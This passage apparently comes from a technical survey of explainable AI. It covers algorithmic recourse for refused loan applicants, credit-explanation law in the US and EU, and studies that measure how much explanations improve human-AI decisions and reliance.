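Side effects can also help. Budde and colleagues point out that savings depend on salary, so advice to increase both separately may demand more than necessary. However, a bank rarely knows the true equations relating these features. It can estimate them from past data, but only by assuming which features influence which, and a wrong assumption can produce advice that fails.

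### Scoring features by how many changes would work

Lenders in the United States usually send refused applicants a short list of reasons instead of a plan. According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, many choose the reasons by taking the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness instead:

responsiveness of feature j = (feasible changes to j that reverse the decision) / (all feasible changes to j)

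Suppose a bank's model also uses savings, recorded in steps of £1,000, and another refused applicant could add anything from £1,000 to £10,000. The bank would approve the loan if they added £5,000 or more. Six of the ten possible increases would reverse the decision, so savings has a score of 0.6. Age has a score of 0 because the applicant cannot change it. The calculation includes side effects, so adding two years to someone's account history also adds two years to their age.

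The score has a narrow purpose. If a letter names a feature without giving an amount, the feature with the highest score offers the best chance to someone who picks an amount at random. A score of 0.6 does not mean that this applicant has a 60% chance of success, because the score gives an increase of £10,000 the same weight as one of £1,000, although the larger one is much harder. The basic version also rules out only changes that nobody could make, so it overestimates what most people can do.

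A program can compute the scores for any model by running the model on every feasible change, or on a random sample of changes if there are too many. If 500 random changes to a feature all fail, the lender can be 99% confident that fewer than about 1% of the possible changes would work.

Sometimes every feature scores zero. This happens to our first applicant, because a £5,000 raise gives 0.62, a £10,000 repayment gives 0.68, and a few more years in the job would not reach 0.70 either. The applicant can still succeed by combining changes, but other people have no recourse. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders check which is the case, warn applicants who need to make several changes together, and notify regulators or the model's developers about predictions that nobody can change.

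### How often SHAP and LIME offered no recourse

Cheon and colleagues tested the lenders' practice on three public credit data sets: HELOC (5,842 people), German Credit (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). For each person the model refused, they took the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores and checked whether changing any one of them could reverse the decision. The table gives the percentage of refused people for whom none of these four changes could reverse it. The first column of numbers gives the percentage for whom no change to a single feature in the data could.

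| Data set and model | No feature works alone | None of LIME's top four works | None of SHAP's top four works | None of SHAP's top four changeable features works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 59.0 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 74.7 | 93.2 | 82.3 | 79.6 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 25.8 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 65.1 |
| German Credit, boosted trees | 31.8 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 67.3 |
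| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 27.6 | 65.5 | 46.8 | 33.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 24.0 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 30.6 |

Much of the failure on HELOC comes from the models. With boosted trees, 53% of refused people had no recourse, and another 22% needed to change several features at once. On German Credit, the failures came mostly from the choice of features. Three quarters of the people refused by the logistic regression could have been approved by changing one feature, but SHAP's top four never included that feature. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, reduced the failures in every case but did not come close to eliminating them on German Credit.

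Lists chosen by responsiveness were certain to include only features that worked, because Cheon and colleagues scored the lists by the same test they had used to choose the features. The result for SHAP and LIME is more informative because it measures how often a common practice fails at a task those methods were not designed for.

Even a responsive feature can mislead someone who doesn't know how far to change it, or in which direction. In a version of Give Me Some Credit with continuous values, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they cut this to 66%, but not if they cut it to 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained any feature that worked in the expected direction and kept working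 beyond some threshold. A useful letter therefore has to include amounts, and if a bank would have to advise people to earn less, it should probably fix the model.

### Why recourse and robustness can conflict

The loan officer wants similar applicants to get similar explanations, and two applicants who compare their letters might want the same. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that an explanation method cannot always provide both this robustness and recourse.

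An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its scores point toward a change that achieves the person's goal whenever such a change is within reach. Only the direction of the scores matters, not their size. A method is robust if its scores are continuous, so that they never jump between two nearly identical people. For any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, the theorem shows that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

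For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, and outputs f(x) = x². A person needs an output of at least 1 and can move x by at most 1.2.

- At x = 0.3, moving right by 0.7 is enough. Moving left gets no further than −0.9, where the output is 0.81. The score must be positive.
- At x = −0.3, the situation is reversed, so the score must be negative.
- A continuous score that is negative at −0.3 and positive at 0.3 has to be zero somewhere in between.

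The score must be negative just below −0.2 and positive just above 0.2, so it has to reach zero between those points or at one of them. Everyone in that range has more options than most people, because they can succeed by moving in either direction, yet someone there gets a score of zero, which indicates neither direction.

How far people can move also matters. With a limit of 0.9, moving left works only for people at −0.1 or below, and moving right works only for people at 0.1 or above. Nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 has recourse, so the score can pass through zero there without failing anyone.

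Existing methods sacrifice either continuity or recourse. SmoothGrad's score for x² is 2x, which is continuous but zero at x = 0, so it provides no recourse there. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if there is any, but it is discontinuous at 0, since a person at 0.01 has to move to 1 and a person at −0.01 has to move to −1.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automated check of profile photos. Their model squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background. For one rejected photo, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods gave practically the same score to every pixel. A darker background would have got the photo accepted, but none of the explanations indicated this.

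There are several ways around the theorem:

- **Offer several options.** Near x = 0, the explanation can list both directions, so people at 0.01 and −0.01 get the same advice. One option still disappears where it goes out of reach, but the other remains.
- **Use a model with a simple approval region.** If every blend of two approved profiles would also be approved, the nearest approved profile is unique and changes smoothly from person to person. Linear models meet this condition when there are no limits on what people can change, but most complex models do not.
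- **Explain in terms of different features.** The photo model is simple if the explanation refers to contrast instead of individual pixels. This helps only if the person knows how to increase contrast.
- **Accept the jumps.** Points where the nearest counterfactual is not unique are rare in a mathematical sense, but many people may be close to one.

When none of these works, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, since it is the purpose of the explanation. This seems right for our applicant, because a letter that differs from a neighbour's is a smaller problem than one that doesn't help them change the decision. The theorem shows only that the conflict arises for some models, but the researchers expect it for most models more complex than a linear one. The applicant who could cut their credit use to 66% but not to 55% faced a model of this kind.

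### What a particular person can change

Nobody can become younger, but other limits on what people can change are personal. A bank cannot tell from a loan application whether someone is able to earn more, since caring for a relative, for example, may rule out longer hours. Budde and colleagues tested how much such personal limits matter using simulated loan data. They randomly chose which of four features each person could change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They used two programs to recommend actions. The first used the full causal equations to search a grid of possible actions for each person, and accepted only plausible results. The second was a neural network trained to recommend actions, which was much faster but treated plausibility as a preference rather than a requirement.

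| Features each person can change | Full search: people with working advice | Neural network: people with working advice | Neural network: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The neural network appears to do better, but often by recommending profiles less typical than the person's original one. Such advice may be hard to carry out, and models are less reliable on unusual data. A bank that reported only the share of people with working advice would miss these problems.

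Budde and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand which features they cannot change and how hard the others would be to change. This would avoid giving someone an impossible plan, but many people would then learn that there is no plan for them. The limits in the experiment were random, so the percentages do not estimate how many real applicants would have no plan. The experiment does show that claims of near-universal recourse can depend on assuming that everyone can change everything.

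### Advice that stops working

A recourse plan usually takes months to carry out, and the bank may change its model or its cut-off in the meantime. A plan is durable if it still works when the applicant returns. The plan that requires the least change is especially fragile because it barely clears the cut-off. Ours would reach exactly 0.70, so if the bank raised the cut-off to 0.71, the applicant would be rejected after two years of effort.

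The advice itself can raise the cut-off if applicants compete for a fixed number of loans or places. In an example from Ceccon and colleagues, a lender accepts the two best of four candidates, and the lower of the two scores 0.51. The two rejected candidates improve to about 0.51 and apply again alongside two newcomers, one of whom scores higher, so at least one person who followed the lender's advice is rejected again.

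In their larger simulations, people could give up, fail to make a change, or wait before reapplying. When the advice was based on the most recent cut-off, only about 40% of those who followed it and reapplied were accepted. Ceccon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to choose a higher target score. This made the advice much more reliable, but fewer people managed to follow it. Guaranteeing the advice for five rounds of applications instead of one required an even higher target, which made the trade-off worse.

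Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found an even weaker effect of aiming at the old cut-off. Across four real and two synthetic data sets, it required effort from people but barely increased the share of those initially rejected who were later accepted. This is partly because advice doesn't increase the number of loans. If a lender accepts 40% of applicants each time, at most two thirds of the 60% it rejected can be accepted next time, and only by displacing everyone who was accepted before.

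Jabbari's alternative sets a higher target and also decides who should receive advice. On one synthetic data set, extending the advice to everyone who could reach their target raised acceptance only from 13.9% to 14.4%, while the effort spent on failed attempts more than doubled. Withholding advice can therefore spare people wasted effort, but it also creates a new way to treat groups unequally. The method's objective does not require equal treatment. On the Adult income data, the method recommended action to 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and acceptance rose about twice as much for the men.

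These results matter less to a bank that lends to everyone above a fixed cut-off. Such a bank could promise to honour its advice for a stated period, as long as the applicant's other circumstances have not worsened. The bank, rather than the applicant, would then bear the risk that its model changes.

Without such a promise, a method has to anticipate how the model might change. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods designed for this. They generated advice for up to 50 people using a neural network trained on German Credit, then checked it on a network trained on South German Credit. With six of the methods, the advice worked under both networks for between 34% and 76% of people. With the seventh, LARR, it worked for 100%. South German Credit is a corrected version of German Credit, not a later sample, so the test is better evidence of how advice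 survives a correction of the data than of how it survives a change in the economy.

### Reproducing the published results

LARR's perfect score did not carry over to other data. In the same benchmark, using the COMPAS dataset, it found working advice for everyone when the model was linear but for nobody when the model was a neural network. The score of CFVAE, a method that learns to generate realistic profiles, fell from 100% to 38%. A bank that uses a complex model therefore cannot rely on results for a simple one.

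Ahmed and colleagues implemented 27 recourse methods and tried to reproduce the main claims in the original papers. Only three methods (APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace) had all their tested quantitative claims fully verified. For ROAR, an early method for durable recourse, 36 of 72 numbers came within 15% of the published value. For Diverse Dist., which generates several options, 57 of 132 numbers did.

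The benchmark shows that much of the published evidence is hard to confirm, not that the other 24 methods failed. Some papers had no public code or data, and Ahmed and colleagues checked only a small example or part of the original experiment. For instance, they confirmed that the method by Wachter and colleagues finds changes that cross the cut-off, but they did not repeat the original case studies.

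The methods also differed in how many features they changed, which a success rate alone does not measure. For the COMPAS network, the nearest-counterfactual method changed one feature on average but found working advice for only 74% of people. RBR, which is designed for durability, succeeded for everyone but changed all seven features, including some that describe the person's criminal history. These results depend on settings that Ahmed and colleagues mostly took from the original papers, so tuning might improve them.

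### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, main reasons. The lender cannot only say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally give up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

A legally adequate reason does not have to be actionable. The official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can name "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The lender must also disclose the actual reasons, whether or not the applicant can do anything about them. This makes sense given the purposes Cheon and colleagues list for these notices, which include helping people discover discrimination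 and correct errors in their data as well as recourse. For example, an applicant who is told that a bankruptcy counted against them can object if it never happened, even though saving more would not change the record.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could use responsiveness scores in place of SHAP and LIME to comply with the law. This seems risky because a feature whose change would reverse the decision did not necessarily cause the low score, so a lender that listed only responsive features might leave out a principal reason. A lender also cannot withhold its reasons from someone who has no recourse. It would be safer to send the actual reasons and add a separate plan for getting approved.

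The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this did not amount to a binding right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

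The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the court's concern was that people can understand and challenge a decision, and it did not require that they be able to change the data, so "You would have been accepted if you were ten years older" could contribute to a legally adequate explanation. The ruling also concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not cover our applicant if the loan officer genuinely reconsiders the model's recommendation.

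Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not have that limit. It covers decisions that are based on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An affected person who considers these effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues note in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* that legal scholars dispute whether the Act requires explanation methods such as SHAP. In their own guidance for choosing a method, they recommend actionable explanations for people subject to a decision, but Article 86 does not require explanations to be actionable.

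Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal covers Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Chapter III also contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so if it were postponed, a lender could argue that the right in Article 86 has no practical effect until those rules apply.

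### Evidence from people

None of the recourse experiments described above followed people who had been refused a loan. The researchers used distance or a made-up score to represent effort, and they simulated who would give up and who would reapply.

A study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) casts doubt on distance as a measure of effort. They asked 362 participants whether they would accept suggested changes and act on them. Acceptance did not correlate with how far the change was from the person's current situation. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes and about the same for the rest. A method that slightly shortens a plan may therefore not affect whether anyone follows it.

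Budde and colleagues cite psychological and qualitative research suggesting that people are more satisfied with a system, and trust it more, if they can first rank the changes they would prefer to make. But satisfaction and stated willingness are weak evidence about a plan that takes two years. Lenders can better find out what works, because they can record the advice each refused applicant receives, whether the applicant returns, and what the lender decides the second time.

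## Measuring what an explanation is worth to a decision

An explanation for a loan officer should lead to better loan decisions, but researchers seldom measure whether it does. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, Timo Speith presented early results from a literature review that had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. In the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly add that many explanation methods are never tested on people. They also found that human-AI team performance was among the criteria missing or poorly defined in the taxonomy they started from.

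Companies mostly rely on automatic scores too. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. The five from large technology companies said automated judges are almost always the default for evaluating generated text, because there is rarely time to collect human judgements. One interviewee said the biggest problem was making sense of the scores.

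### Property scores and people's accuracy

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether automatic scores for heatmaps predict how much the heatmaps help people. They showed 320 people photographs, each with an image classifier's label and its confidence in that label, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw either a heatmap or three similar training images from the predicted class.

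| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on varied images (ImageNet) | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap from GradCAM, a gradient method | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most influential pixels | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, made without using the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
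| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A heatmap unrelated to the classifier was about as useful as GradCAM. The study's three automatic scores, which measure how well a heatmap matches a box that people drew around the object, correlated poorly with participants' accuracy. This is not surprising, since a heatmap can cover a dog perfectly without showing whether the classifier got the breed right. A faithful heatmap can also score poorly if the classifier relies on the background, because it will highlight pixels outside the box.

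The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it, so the percentages do not estimate accuracy in ordinary use. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods in such comparisons also differ in appearance and complexity, so a difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to one property. To avoid this problem, their time-series experiment varied only faithfulness. Less faithful explanations were not always less useful.

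*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that individual automatic scores for counterfactual explanations correlated only weakly with human ratings, and that the correlations varied from one data set to another. Combining several scores did not reliably improve predictions of human ratings and often made the predictions worse.

### Ratings and proxy tasks

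Even a score that predicted people's ratings perfectly could favour the wrong explanation, because people do not always prefer the explanation that helps them most. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer with either four plates it identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

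In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real one. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the fat content |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
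| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 with plates, 3.40 with ingredients | 3.44 with plates, 3.68 with ingredients |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% with plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with plates, 48% with ingredients |

Neither people's ratings on the real task nor their accuracy on the proxy task showed that the similar plates would help them catch more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

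The advantage in catching errors made little difference overall. When the AI was right, participants were 78% accurate with similar plates and 81% accurate with ingredients. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, accuracy across all questions works out to about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. Participants who had recommendations without explanations scored 68%, so both kinds of explanation helped, but neither raised accuracy above the AI's own 75%.

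Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal in preferences to mental effort. People predicting an AI's answer have to study the explanation, so they prefer the one that is easier to use. People making their own decision can skip it, and a list of ingredients may make the AI look competent even if they don't check it. In a small follow-up study that fits this account, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, and 8 preferred the similar plates. Counterfactual simulatability, the prediction test for self-explanations, has the same weakness when the observers would not normally read an explanation so carefully.

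### Starting from the decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it could improve, or does improve, a particular decision. The researcher first has to specify four things, which they illustrate with a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy:

- **The action** is what the decision-maker chooses, here whether to test the patient.
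- **The state** is the unknown fact that matters, here whether the patient has the disease.
- **The utility** is a score for each combination of action and state. Testing a sick patient scores 1, testing a healthy one scores 0, and not testing scores 0.5 either way.
- **The signal** is the information available, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction and an explanation.

The researcher also needs to know how likely each state is and how the signals relate to it. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. Testing everyone would score 0.3 on average and testing nobody would score 0.5, so the best possible average score without further information is 0.5.

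Now suppose the patients' data show that a quarter of them have a 90% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. The overall risk is still 30%, but the doctor can now choose to test only the high-risk patients. The average score is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the information is worth 0.1.

Let R_I be the average score of an ideal decision-maker who has information I, knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The value of the patient data X is R_X − R_∅, where ∅ means no information about the individual patient.

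### Why an ideal decision-maker needs no explanation

An explanation adds nothing to this score. LIME, SHAP and similar methods calculate the explanation Z from the patient's data and the model's prediction Ŷ, so someone who has both could in principle work it out:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

LIME's random sampling does not change this, because the randomness is unrelated to whether the patient is sick. If the doctor has all of the model's inputs, the prediction adds no information either.

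The result depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. This person can give the exact probability of disease from an X-ray, so they have nothing to learn from a model trained on thousands of scans. Real doctors may overlook a faint shadow, be unable to combine twenty measurements in their heads, or estimate the risk correctly and still choose the wrong action. An explanation can help with any of these problems, so its value always comes from a limitation of the person using it.

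So an explanation can be useful without containing much information about the patient. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about patients with pacemakers might prompt the doctor to rely on their own examination, even though it doesn't reveal whether this patient is sick.

### Theoretic, human-complementary and behavioural value

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that compare what an explanation could achieve with what it does achieve. Suppose 250 of 1,000 patients have the 90% risk. The doctor recognizes and tests 150 of them without an explanation and 200 with one. The doctor never tests a low-risk patient.

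| Quantity | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal score with the patient data, minus ideal score without it | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal score with the patient data, minus ideal score with only the doctor's unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 |
| Behavioural value | Doctor's actual score with the explanation, minus actual score without it | 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02 |

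The explanation had a behavioural value of 0.02, half of the 0.04 improvement still available from perfect use of the data. A researcher who knew only the behavioural value might conclude that the explanation was poor.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given decision, so a researcher can calculate it before choosing a method. If it is tiny, a study of explanations for that decision is probably not worth running.

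However, the human-complementary value measures missing information, and people sometimes decide badly for other reasons. Suppose a confused doctor tests all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones, for a score of 0.20. An ideal observer could reverse every decision and score 0.60, so the human-complementary value is zero, although the doctor could improve by 0.40, four times the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues regard a behavioural value above the theoretic value as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people how common the disease is would already have helped.

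### Results for X-rays, reviews and a model audit

Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12 for the biopsy decision, using hospital records and chest X-rays. This is roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so explanations have reasonable room to help. They also calculated how well an ideal decision-maker would do with only the explanation. Similar past cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores, but every type of explanation contained much less information than the patient data.

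The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the human decisions captured little of the useful information. But the researchers inferred those decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' written reports, and the radiologists might have decided differently. The analysis also gives no behavioural value, because it used existing records.

Two earlier experiments with people did allow a comparison. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and explanations improved their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, the study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a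 gain of 1.

Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing result of the second experiment. This is plausible, but they made the comparison after the results were known. By their own argument, an explanation containing little information can still help people make better use of what they see. In the hotel experiment, a heatmap that highlighted random words improved accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for a real one, and the margins of error overlapped. The random heatmap may have helped by making people read more carefully. The behavioural value includes such effects and cannot separate them from the effect of the explanation's content.

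The third case was an audit to find out whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanation listed between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. An ideal decision-maker needed only three features to get nearly all the available information. Actual accuracy improved by 2 points with three features and 4 with five, so most of the potential improvement was not achieved. However, Qwen3-14B made the "human" decisions, so the result shows how one language model uses such explanations. Like the simulated users in XAIsim2real, these simulated decisions can help researchers choose what to test on people.

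### ILIV-SHAP

An ordinary SHAP chart highlights the features that moved the prediction most, even if the person making the decision has already considered them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, which is designed to show where the model can add information the person hasn't used. ILIV stands for instance-level agent-complementary information value, which is how much a single prediction could improve on the decisions people already make.

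In the biopsy example, suppose the model correctly gives 250 patients a risk of 90%, and the doctor already tests 150 of them but not the other 100. For these 250 patients, an ideal decision-maker who knew only the doctor's decisions would score 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. With the model's prediction, they would test all 250 and score 0.90, so the prediction has an ILIV of 0.16. For the other 750 patients, the prediction does not change the best action, so its ILIV is zero.

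ILIV-SHAP then divides this value among the features using the Shapley rule that SHAP applies to the model's output. A feature's score therefore depends on how much it improves the ideal decision. If loan officers already weigh income correctly but overlook debt, SHAP may give income the larger score, but ILIV-SHAP should give it to debt. The method needs a record of people's unaided decisions on similar cases.

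In a preregistered experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six features and the other only the four that people could understand. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

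Participants saw the model's prediction with no explanation, with a SHAP table, or with a SHAP table that highlighted the most valuable features according to ILIV-SHAP. With the six-feature model, the highlighted table reduced their average error by 6.94 percentage points. The plain SHAP table reduced it by 5.88 points, which was no better than the 5.96 points for the prediction alone.

With the four-feature model, however, the highlighted table reduced the error by only 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 for that model's three groups. The highlights seem to help only when the model has information that people lack, and the researchers created that gap here by disguising two features. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say the method still needs testing in real use.

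The same calculations can show where a human-AI team loses information. Guo, Wu and colleagues analysed an earlier study in which thousands of people tried to identify deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's decisions contained 15% when they worked alone and 30% after they saw the AI's prediction, so they failed to use much of the information the AI provided. They also underused flickering faces as a clue, which would have improved their decisions more than it would have improved the AI's.

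### Measuring reliance

Most studies of human-AI teams count how often people follow right and wrong advice, rather than calculating the value of information. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found no agreement on how to measure this.

The main disagreement is about what the person would have decided without the advice. In a fictional example, a loan officer first judges 100 applications, then sees the model's recommendations and makes the final decisions. The officer's first judgments are right 75 times, and the model's recommendations are right 80 times.

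| Officer's first judgement | Model's advice | Applications | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

By the traditional measure, the officer overrelied on 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but in 5 of those cases the officer had already made the same mistake, so the advice changed nothing.

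A newer approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, considers only the cases where the officer and the model disagree at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of the officer's mistakes that the officer corrects after receiving correct advice, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct judgements that the officer keeps despite wrong advice, here 9 of 15, also 60%.

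Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view and ten the appropriateness view. The other two took a "dominance" view, which considers whether the technology's influence helps or harms the final decision. If the officer, the model and the final decision are all wrong, the case is overreliance under the traditional view, is left out under the appropriateness view, and is "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view. Results from studies that use different measures are therefore hard to compare.

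Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice can also change the behaviour under study. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's. Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure with more than one step, usually with a judgement before the advice, so their results may look better than those of an office where people see the recommendation first.

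Twenty studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most had tasks with a fixed right answer, so their measures are hard to apply to generated text, where part of an answer can be useful and another part wrong.

### Whether participants could have known better

People can have a high rate of overreliance even when they use the advice as well as possible. If nothing in the applications helps the officer tell the model's right recommendations from its wrong ones, the best policy is to follow the model every time, because it is right in 20 of the 35 disagreements. The officer would then get 80 decisions right but have a relative self-reliance of zero.

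Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the study gave them enough information to identify the best one. The best decision does not always turn out well. For example, a doctor who tests a patient with a 90% risk of disease has decided correctly even if the patient is healthy.

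Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants learn that a model predicts delays with 80% accuracy, but not how common delays are. Suppose the model is equally accurate for delayed and punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay has an 80% chance of happening. If only 5% are late, the chance is about 17%, because false alarms far outnumber correctly predicted delays. Participants also see a number described as the model's confidence in its prediction, but nobody explains exactly what it means. If the group with explanations follows more wrong predictions, the researchers cannot tell whether those people reasoned badly or made a sensible guess about how often flights are late.

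Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 39 studied decisions with a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged participants by a different standard from the one that determined their pay. For example, a flat payment gives people no reason to treat one kind of error as worse than another.

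When a study specifies the problem fully, researchers can look for the cause of a poor decision. A doctor might start with the wrong idea of how common the disease is, misread the explanation, adjust their risk estimate too little, or estimate the risk correctly but choose the wrong action. Each error needs a different remedy, and a clearer explanation would fix only the misreading. Participants may also have misunderstood the instructions.

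The comparisons between groups are still valid despite this criticism. If people randomly assigned one explanation catch more errors than people assigned another, the explanation caused the difference, whatever the participants knew. But the difference does not show that the worse group was biased.

### What a bank would need

The value-of-information approach needs labelled outcomes, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused, such as the one at 0.58, would have repaid. With complex data such as X-rays, every image is also unique, so a program that memorized each image and its outcome would look like a perfect decision-maker. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar images and checking that the result holds on new data, but the estimated value then depends on the grouping. A person who sees details that the grouping removed could beat the estimated upper limit.

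The approach also requires agreement on a utility. In the biopsy example, the information is worth 0.10 if not testing scores 0.5, and 0.15 if not testing scores 0.3. If not testing scores 0.05, the information is worth nothing, because even a 10% risk then justifies a test and the doctor should test everyone. A bank would have to decide how much worse a bad loan is than a refused good one before it could calculate what an explanation is worth.

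Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the value for a range of decision thresholds when people cannot agree on the utility. If one explanation is more informative than another at every threshold, it is more informative for any decision about the same unknown fact. But the lowest value over the range can be useless as a summary. In the biopsy example it is zero, because some thresholds are so low or so high that the information never changes the decision.

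The hardest requirement is knowing what the person knows. A loan officer may have met the applicant or heard that a local employer is closing. Researchers can test for such private knowledge by checking whether the officer's decisions improve predictions of repayment made from the model's data. If they do, the upper limit has to include those decisions. But a yes-or-no decision reveals little, because an officer who is almost certain and one who is barely persuaded give the same answer. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for a probability instead, and paying participants by a rule that earns them the most when they report what they believe.

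## How explanations change the decisions of human-AI teams

An explanation can lead people to follow an AI system more often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI is much more accurate than they are, their decisions improve anyway. Fok and Weld point out that a group of experiments used such an AI, so the improvements they reported may only reflect blind trust.

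Suppose a loan officer accepts 80% of the model's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer in a yes-or-no decision, so if p is the model's accuracy, the officer's accuracy is

accuracy = p × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

If the model is right 80% of the time, the team's accuracy is 72%. An explanation that makes the officer 10 percentage points more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations raises accuracy to 78%, although the officer is no better at spotting errors. If the model is right half the time, accuracy would stay at 60% with the same explanation.

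### An AI as accurate as its users

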